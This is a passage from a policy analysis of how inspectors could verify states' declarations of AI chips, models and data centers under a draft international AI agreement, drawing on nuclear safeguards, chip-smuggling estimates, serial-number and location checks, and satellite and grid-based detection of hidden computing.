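A computing threshold for declaring models would go out of date, because AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Uranium with 20 percent U-235, by contrast, is no more useful for a bomb now than it was in 1991. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP would produce what once took 10²⁴. A state joining then could leave out a model as capable as those that earlier members had to list, without breaking the rules. A declaration should therefore include models trained with far less computing than the training ban's limit, and the coalition would have to keep lowering the threshold for declaration.

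#### The cut-off date

South Africa's list described its holdings on a single day. The draft sets a deadline for the register but no common date for the holdings it must list. If one company counted its chips in March and another in June, chips that the second company sold to the first in April would appear on neither list.

Even with a fixed date, a state could sell chips or send weights abroad the day before and truthfully leave them out of its declaration. Requiring states to declare all transfers since an earlier date, such as the start of negotiations, could prevent this omission. The draft's register has no entry for such transfers, though its appendix proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers.

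#### Private and foreign owners

The AEC and Eskom owned everything on South Africa's list, but a government declaring AI chips would depend on private companies for most of its information. Like the South African officials who had never heard of the uranium work at Somchem, the government could unknowingly leave things out. Under the draft, each government would be responsible for all the chips in its jurisdiction, whoever owns them, and would be expected to require reports from the owners. The United States set a precedent in 1998, when it passed a law to make its private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

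Under that rule, an American company's data center in Norway would be on Norway's list. This makes sense for chips, because Norway can send its police to the building. It works less well for models, because the company might train a model in Norway and keep the only copy of the weights in the United States. Both countries would then need to list the model.

#### Computing rented abroad

A company can also train a model on rented chips in another country. Under the draft, the country with the chips would register them, but the company's government would have nothing to declare. Baker and colleagues propose that both the owners and the users of chips report. Each large rental would then appear twice, and inspectors could compare the two entries. The reports would also help to assign blame, because a cloud company that reported a customer's violation would probably be innocent, while one that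 said nothing might be complicit.

Chips in countries outside the agreement would not appear on any register. Each member could list the chips its own companies rent there, but inspectors would have no right to visit the data centers to check.

#### Military sites

The draft's register does not exempt military chips. Sensitive sites would have more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other members may think this special treatment is unfair.

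A state could list the location and chip count of a military data center without revealing what it does there. Baker and colleagues consider information about ownership much less sensitive than information about use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But leaving military sites off the list would defeat its purpose. Armscor built most of South Africa's bombs inside a vehicle-testing ground, and a state with a secret AI project would have good reason to put it on an army base.

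#### Past work

South Africa did not have to reveal its weapons program, and some governments would want to keep their old AI projects private too. They could argue that an agreement to stop future training doesn't need a history of past training, and that states will refuse to join if they have to disclose embarrassing projects. The MIRI draft effectively adopts this position.

South Africa had to declare the highly enriched uranium that its program had produced. An AI declaration that listed only chips would leave out the product, the models trained on them. A reasonable compromise would require only the history that inspectors need to check what a state has now. The state would have to declare a model's size, which chips it was trained on and in which month, but not what its army wanted the model for. Some governments would still prefer secrecy, as South Africa's did until 1993.

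### Keeping records before joining

Inspectors can check past AI training only if the records survive. Many of South Africa's plant records survived, largely by luck, but most of the weapons program's papers did not. The MIRI draft forbids states to destroy chips without supervision but has no similar rule for records, either before or after a state joins.

A duty to preserve records could begin when negotiations do. It would cover chip purchases, electricity bills, logs of which chips ran which jobs, and records of where the weights were copied. Because a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined it, the negotiating governments could pass their own laws in the meantime. The coalition could also require later applicants to produce several years of records as a condition of entry.

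Companies would object that the records contain trade secrets and personal data, and that storing them in one place would attract thieves. This is a serious concern, especially for training code. A company could keep the records itself and give the coalition only a digital fingerprint of them, as the data-center proposal does for network traffic. If anyone later altered a file, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprint would not prove that the original file was accurate or complete, but it would stop a company from changing its records once it knew what inspectors were looking for.

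A state that intends to cheat may destroy its records anyway, but a duty to preserve them would make the destruction itself a violation, which it was not in South Africa.

### Time to correct mistakes

First declarations contain errors even when a state is trying to be accurate. South Africa's 1991 figures, for example, left out some highly enriched uranium scrap. An AI register would probably need more corrections, because under the MIRI draft, authorities would be expected to spend two years finding the smallest groups of chips.

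Yet the draft gives a state no period to correct its register without risking a penalty. Violations can lead to sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, military action, so an official who found a forgotten room of chips in the second year would have a strong reason to say nothing. A penalty-free period would make it safer to report the room.

It would also let a dishonest government declare very little, wait to see what inspectors found, and then "correct" only those items. Iraq's successive "full, final and complete" declarations and Syria's repeated amendments show how long a state can keep this up. Scher and colleagues raise a related worry that phasing in the register would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

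Narrowing the protection would reduce both problems. It could apply only to omissions that a state reports before inspectors ask about them, and only if nobody has used the chips for banned training since the agreement began. How long the protection lasts could depend on the number of chips. A state would not forget a data center with 10,000 chips, so there is no reason to excuse its absence from the first register. For groups of 16 to 100 chips, the two years in the draft's timetable would be a reasonable limit.

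### Comparing the declaration with other evidence

About once a year, IAEA analysts compare what a state reported with what inspectors found and with outside information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The agency calls this state evaluation. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the tools these analysts use and looked for AI equivalents. She discussed three tools in detail and presented the work at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

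She thinks a public database of AI information would be the easiest to set up. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company.

Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can already send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as information about their trade in uranium ore concentrate, the kind of material that South Africa could leave off its list. Similarly, the reports that AI developers publish with new models could also include safety test results or the amount of computing used.

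The IAEA tool closest to a declaration is an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware, from chips and memory to cooling systems. She gives it a low rating because no organization has the power to demand one. An agreement like the one MIRI proposes would create such an organization, so the rating is little evidence of how well an inventory would work once states had signed.

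Her ratings also measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal about whether a declaration is complete. A database of public information can't show that a state has declared everything, since a secret data center may leave no public trace. But it can contradict a declaration or show inspectors where to look, as outside tips about Building 5000 and Vastrap did in South Africa.

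## Counting chips from sales and production records

Inspectors could learn much more from the companies that make and sell AI chips than from public reports. A chip passes through several companies' books before it reaches a data center, and inspectors could use those books to estimate how many chips a state should have:

expected stock = imports + domestic production − exports − retired chips

Each term covers everything up to the cut-off date. Imports include smuggled chips, and retired chips are those that have broken or been scrapped. If the expected stock is larger than the declared stock, the state may be hiding chips, or at least one of the four estimates may be wrong.

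### Who keeps the records

| Company or agency | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia | Chips sold, by model and buyer | Where the buyer sent them next |
| Foundries, the factories that make chips to others' designs | Silicon wafers processed for each designer | Who bought the finished chips |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory | Memory sold for use in AI chips | How many chips the memory went into |
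| Server assemblers | Serial numbers and the first buyer | Later resales |
| Customs agencies | Declared shipments across the border | Smuggled and mislabeled goods |
| Cloud companies | Chips installed and who rents them | Chips that other companies own |

A few companies design and manufacture most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia designs the majority, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and two or three companies make most of the memory. A country without its own chip industry would therefore find it hard to buy a million chips without leaving records abroad. Inspectors could also check one company's books against another's. If a designer reported selling a million chips but had bought enough processors and memory for 1.2 million, it would have to account for the difference.

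Production capacity gives a further check, because a factory already running at its limit would have to displace orders from paying customers to make chips secretly, and those customers would notice. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, quotes an executive at the chip company Broadcom who calls TSMC's capacity a bottleneck (CNAS, 2026).

The records are awkward to combine because they use different units. Foundries count wafers and assemblers count servers, and the number of chips in a server varies, with one system discussed below holding 72.

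Nobody has yet put all these records together. When the US Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought many Nvidia chips, it had to ask Nvidia in May 2025 for the sales records (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Nvidia's chief executive could not say how many chips his company had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His staff can presumably look up the number, but an inspector would need that number for every customer of every supplier.

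### Tracking chips instead of looking for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. They worry about distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They think a state determined to cheat would pay for this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent.

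A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so one more small site would not stand out. A site with the same computing power also becomes harder to spot over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as they did the year before.

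They add that a search for data centers would turn up many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to other kinds of computing. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open to inspectors. Chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict, and fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones, so inspectors could monitor production at those plants.

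This is a convincing case for tracking new chips, but a weaker one for verifying a first declaration, which consists entirely of chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of these chips were in circulation and that they knew of no central record of them. They expect inspectors to find older chips through self-reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers, which they consider less reliable than tracking new ones from the factory. They therefore want governments to start tracking chips before there is an agreement. They also want inspectors to monitor data center construction, but do not want the whole system to depend on it.

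### An invented example

Suppose inspectors are checking the register of a country that neither makes nor exports AI chips. The figures here are invented. Foreign companies have delivered about 1,000,000 chips, with a standard error of 30,000. Owners have retired about 60,000, with a standard error of 20,000. The government declares 900,000.

expected stock = 1,000,000 − 60,000 = 940,000

discrepancy = 940,000 − 900,000 = 40,000

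If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

standard error of the discrepancy = √(30,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 36,000

Two standard errors come to about 72,000. An honest country could easily show a gap of 40,000, so the inspectors would have no grounds to accuse this one.

But 40,000 chips can do a lot of training. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, they could supply:

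40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 140 times the MIRI draft treaty's limit on training runs. The assumed speed is also cautious, less than half what Scher and colleagues assume for an H100. As with the Y-Plant's uranium, the margin of error is larger than the gap, so the balance can't show whether the missing amount is hidden or never existed.

Better sales records would reduce the combined standard error, but it would have to fall to 20,000 for a gap of 40,000 chips to equal two standard errors. The estimate of retired chips alone contributes 20,000, so the inspectors would need perfect delivery records just to reach that threshold.

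Estimates from sales and production records cannot detect smaller violations. At the same speed, about 290 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. No estimate of a million chips will be accurate to within 290, so inspectors who want to rule out a run of that size have to account for chips one by one.

### Smuggled chips

The example assumes that inspectors know deliveries to within a few percent, but they know far less about deliveries to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have brought in large numbers of them that do not appear in any customs record of AI chips.

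The research group Epoch AI published the most recent detailed estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, providing roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide more than half of the total.

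Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For one, it listed twelve alleged cases of chips being diverted from legitimate sales channels to China. The cases involved about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s because many were newer and faster than the H100. Epoch then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

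The adjustment for undetected cases matters most. Epoch guessed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. The list's total also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up almost 90 percent of its computing power.

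For the other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sold. It took the method from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), in which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public evidence to estimate smuggling in 2024. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, would give about 120,000 chips. Epoch then adjusted the estimate for buyers who bypassed the gray market. Over both years, this method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

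Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year was 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch borrowed much of their method. Epoch also averaged its own two estimates, which share some cases, and this narrowed its range, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies.

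An inspector calculating a chip balance for China would therefore start with an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents in one term. China could leave several hundred thousand chips off its register, and the inspector would not be able to detect the omission from the balance.

#### Prosecutions

Court cases give firmer numbers, but they cover only part of the smuggling and come late. In the largest case that Epoch found, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company. The prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, although they allege that most of the pass-through company's orders ended up there. The cases with firmer figures are much smaller. According to a plea deal in the Hao Global case, 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China.

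More cases followed in the autumn of 2026. Malaysian customs officers found about $12 million worth of AI chips inside 30 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*), and a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

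#### Megaspeed's missing chips

Smuggling also distorts the balance of the country the chips pass through. That country's import records include chips that are no longer there, so an honest government could appear to be hiding them.

Megaspeed is a real example involving a single company. Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, which seems too many to be explained by ordinary breakdowns in under three years. Some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China.

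Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The United States blacklisted the company later that month. A year after the gap became known, nobody had publicly accounted for the chips, even though they had one known owner and one main supplier.

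### Chips made at home, broken or resold

A country that makes its own chips does not need to smuggle them, and inspectors have no foreign seller's records to check. China is the most important case. The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group, says Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year. The group wants tighter export controls and uses the figure to argue that China still depends on Western chips, so a low number helps its case. It gives no date for the figure and doesn't cover other Chinese manufacturers.

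Inspectors would need the foundries' own logs to do better. They would also have to know how many working chips the factory gets from each wafer, because a factory that understated this number could keep the undeclared chips. Records of memory and equipment purchases offer some protection. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines and other critical components could probably prevent secret production for years.

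The number of retired chips is the easiest figure to falsify, because often only the owner knows what happened to them. A government could claim that 60,000 chips had failed when only 20,000 had, and keep the other 40,000. The MIRI draft's rule on certified destruction would prevent this for chips lost after the state joined the agreement, but not for chips that owners threw away before then. For those earlier chips, inspectors could look at warranty claims, scrap dealers' receipts and the seller's records of replacements.

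Resale inside a country leaves the national total unchanged, but the seller's records no longer show where the chip is. Many of the resales are small. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips in China in 2024, according to Epoch, and many had only dozens of chips a month. Selling the chips is legal there, so the distributors advertise, which helps journalists count them. But the distributors may not keep records an inspector could use.

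A chip balance also doesn't show who uses the chips. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located in other countries, and Epoch left those chips out.

### How quickly a register ages

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a complete register that is not updated would cover only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power after a year. The MIRI draft requires an update every 90 days, but the stock would still grow by about a quarter between updates.

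A given percentage error also becomes more serious as the stock grows. A 3 percent error is 30,000 chips in a stock of one million, but 75,000 in a stock of 2.5 million. A state that had really given up frontier AI might buy fewer chips, but would probably still want new ones to run existing models.

If inspectors started recording every new chip now, the unrecorded older chips would soon make up a minority of the world's computing power. Hidden old chips would then matter less, but they would still work, so the threat would remain.

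### Matching serial numbers

Serial numbers let inspectors identify which chips are unaccounted for, instead of only estimating how many. In the invented example, they could ask every supplier for the serial numbers of the chips it had delivered and compare them with the register. If the suppliers' lists contained all 1,000,000 chips, about 100,000 of the numbers would not be in the register. The government would have to show that it had scrapped or exported those particular chips. If it could do so for 60,000, the inspectors would have a list of the remaining chips, about 40,000, and each chip's last recorded buyer.

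That is much better evidence than a gap of 40,000 with a margin of 72,000. But the method works only for chips on the suppliers' lists. A smuggled chip would be listed as delivered to another country, so the inspectors would need lists from around the world, and other countries would have to say which of their chips had gone missing. Chips that the state had made secretly would not be on any list.

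#### Random samples

Comparing two lists does not prove that the chips exist, and nobody can examine a million of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit the declared data centers and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1 percent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. This tests whether the register is correct, but not whether it is complete.

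To test completeness, they should draw the sample from the suppliers' lists and ask the government to produce those chips. If the state had hidden 40,000 of the million delivered, each draw would have a 4 percent chance of picking a hidden chip:

chance of picking at least one in 75 draws = 1 − 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 95 percent

A sample of only 75 chips would therefore probably include a hidden one. On average, it would include three hidden chips and four or five that owners had really retired. The government would say that it had retired all seven or eight, so the test depends on how well inspectors can check that claim.

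Small violations again take much more work to detect. To have the same chance of picking one of the 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspectors would have to draw more than 10,000 chips.

A state could also put false serial numbers on cheap or broken chips. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that would let inspectors check a chip's identity without trusting its label. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would be safe from a capable government that could take the chips apart.

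#### The servers in Shanghai

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips were at a Shanghai data center linked to the businesswoman who used to control Megaspeed. Reporters identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The chips were in a 72-chip system assembled by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte.

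Gigabyte checked its records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The customer had been required to promise in writing not to divert the servers. Gigabyte also believed it had later made small shipments to the same customer.

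Once someone had the serial numbers, they were matched within days. But that was about a year after the sale, and it happened because reporters had obtained documents from inside China. Without those documents, Gigabyte's records would have shown an ordinary sale to Malaysia. Inspectors with the right to ask the Malaysian customer to produce the servers could have found the problem from the sales records alone.

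According to Reuters, financial records also showed that companies linked to the same businesswoman had used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment to raise financing, much of it listed at the Shanghai site. An owner who borrows against hidden chips has to describe them to a lender, so loan registers could be a useful check on private companies. They would not cover chips that a government paid for itself.

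### Checking location from a distance

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes the method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

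The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device near the server could then respond in the chip's place. It also works only for chips that are running and connected. A state that wanted to hide chips would keep them off any network that inspectors could reach. A missing response would be suspicious only if inspectors already knew from sales records that the chip existed, so location checks can supplement those records but not replace them.

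Opinions differ on how soon the checks could be ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS study by Avellar (2026), includes them among measures that the United States could introduce in about a year, using security features that chips already have. Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years. The estimates differ largely because they assume different opponents. Avellar wants to make smuggling more expensive and considers a check worthwhile even if some smugglers evade it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a powerful government holds the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Their assumption fits a declaration better, because the state making the declaration controls the chips.

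Avellar compares several other checks:

| Check | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective | Costly, so best kept for high-risk exports |
| Live video inspection | Cheaper than a visit | The owner could stage it or use AI to fake the video |
| Response-time check | Cheap, almost continuous | Little information while chips are in transit or storage |
| Background check on the buyer | Can expose a hidden owner before the sale | Does not follow the chips afterward |
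| Comparing the buyer's stated use with its known business | Uses public records | A plausible business may still misuse the chips |

She suggests combining them, for example by using response times for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. But a visit is not always enough. Epoch cites a $120 million order, arranged by a broker who called himself William, that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm the installation. Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

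Avellar thinks export enforcement would be a good place to test methods for a future AI agreement. It would show whether the technology works and what it costs, but it would be a less realistic test of cooperation. A chip exporter can refuse to sell to a customer who won't allow checks, whereas inspectors verifying a declaration can't take back chips that a state already owns.

### What the law required in 2026

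The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls, can already inspect exported chips and make checks a condition of export. Avellar reports that in July 2026 BIS was struggling to use its existing methods because it had a small budget and outdated technology. She suggests that private auditors could do some of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

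Congress was considering a stronger rule, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has an interest in saying it. But Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive described the tool as a way to detect smuggling but added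 that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026. First, the Commerce Department could choose inspections as the only check, and the bill calls for "periodic" ones without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Second, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both objections follow from the wording of the bill.

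In early December the Chip Security Act was still not law. Its supporters hoped to include it in the annual defense bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip-export measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the act passes, it will apply only to chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would not help inspectors check what the United States declares about chips that American companies keep at home.

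## Finding and inspecting data centers

Sales records can suggest that 40,000 chips are missing, as in the invented example, but they can't show where the chips are. If the chips are running, they are in one or more buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Inspectors can look for those buildings from outside before they ask to go in.

### What outsiders can see

A large AI data center is fairly easy to recognize from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Records can also reveal a data center. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for the diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the address, the owner and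 blueprints. Some grid operators announce large new connections. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* also suggests monitoring job advertisements and water use.

Finding a data center is harder than recognizing one. Epoch's researchers often start from a news report or company announcement, then search satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

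Once analysts have an address, images are a good way to expose false or premature statements. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where the permits allowed 15.

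Images can also help show whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because moving fan blades had left colored smears in the image. Thermal images could provide better evidence, since a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel, probably sharp enough to pick out individual buildings.

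### What Epoch AI has found

In November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, excluding cooling. It estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier the share was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

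These percentages are not detection rates, because Epoch focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of their owners are not hiding them. Epoch also calculates the world total from chip sales, so errors in those estimates affect its coverage figure. Still, after more than a year of public work, a capable group of outsiders had probably not located about half of the world's AI computing power.

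To estimate a site's power, Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They then calculate:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW. The researchers tuned the model partly on the sites they used to check it, so the errors could be larger elsewhere. They once got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because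 they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

Converting power into computing adds another error, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Inner Mongolia site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For Colossus 2, a newer xAI site in Memphis, Epoch's figures imply 0.85 kilowatts. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could be wrong about a site's computing power by a factor of 2.5, even with a perfect power estimate.

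### How detection depends on size

No published study measures how often analysts find data centers that a government is trying to hide. The closest evidence is a small test that Koopmanschap and Barten report. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that recognizes data centers on a set of known sites. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a rate, and the result is weak evidence about disguised sites.

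*Introducing Plan A* gives a far more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. This is a judgment about a hypothetical deal in which both governments cooperate, and it relies on customer records as well as the visibility of giant data centers. The remaining 1.5 percent would still be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

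Clymer's results fit what engineers know about cooling:

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

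The 40,000 missing chips would fall in that range if they were all in one place. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw:

40,000 × 1.4 kW = 56,000 kW = 56 MW

The estimate depends on the type of chip and the power assumed for it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) allows about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, which would give about 65 MW. Newer chips do the same work with less power.

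A 56 MW load is as much as about 47,000 American homes use, but only around 4 percent of the capacity of the largest known AI data center, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW of IT power and needs more for cooling. Loads of this size aren't unusual in industry either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and Parshall counts roughly fifty American refineries, steel mills and other industrial sites that use 150 MW or more. A grid operator would certainly know about a 56 MW customer, but couldn't tell from the size of the load that the customer was training AI.

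### Small sites and split training runs

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips instead trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the groups then exchange their changes over an ordinary network connection. Using a simulator by Robi Rahman, Parshall estimated that splitting a run this way usually adds little to the computing it needs, unless there are many small groups with limited memory and slow connections.

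Satellites are of little use for finding small, scattered sites, so Parshall looked at the electricity grid. He considered the largest group of chips that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, equivalent to 16 H100s. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 homes. It draws that power day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they are closed. In one set of measurements from 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 had a load that steady.

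Utilities already find illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. This is a material balance for electricity, and it works much better than the Y-Plant's uranium balance because meters are far more accurate than the measurements of the tails. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

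Some small sites could share a meter with a larger business and would not stand out in the grid data. Inspectors would have to visit likely buildings at random, and Parshall calculates how many. He estimates that about 235,000 American sites could contain a group of 16 chips without its being obvious. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 such groups to finish in two years. If inspectors visited 5,300 sites over that time, or 2.26 percent of the total, then:

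chance of missing all the groups = (1 − 0.0226)¹³¹ ≈ 5 percent

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Groups of 16 chips | Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Spreading a training run over more sites makes each site harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. It also requires more technicians, electricians and landlords, any of whom might disclose it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that it is "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI has an interest in showing that its draft treaty can be enforced, but Parshall's numbers support its conclusion for large runs.

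They don't support it for a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need only one group of 16 chips over the same two years. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the candidate sites, or about 112,000 a year, to have a 95 percent chance of finding that group.

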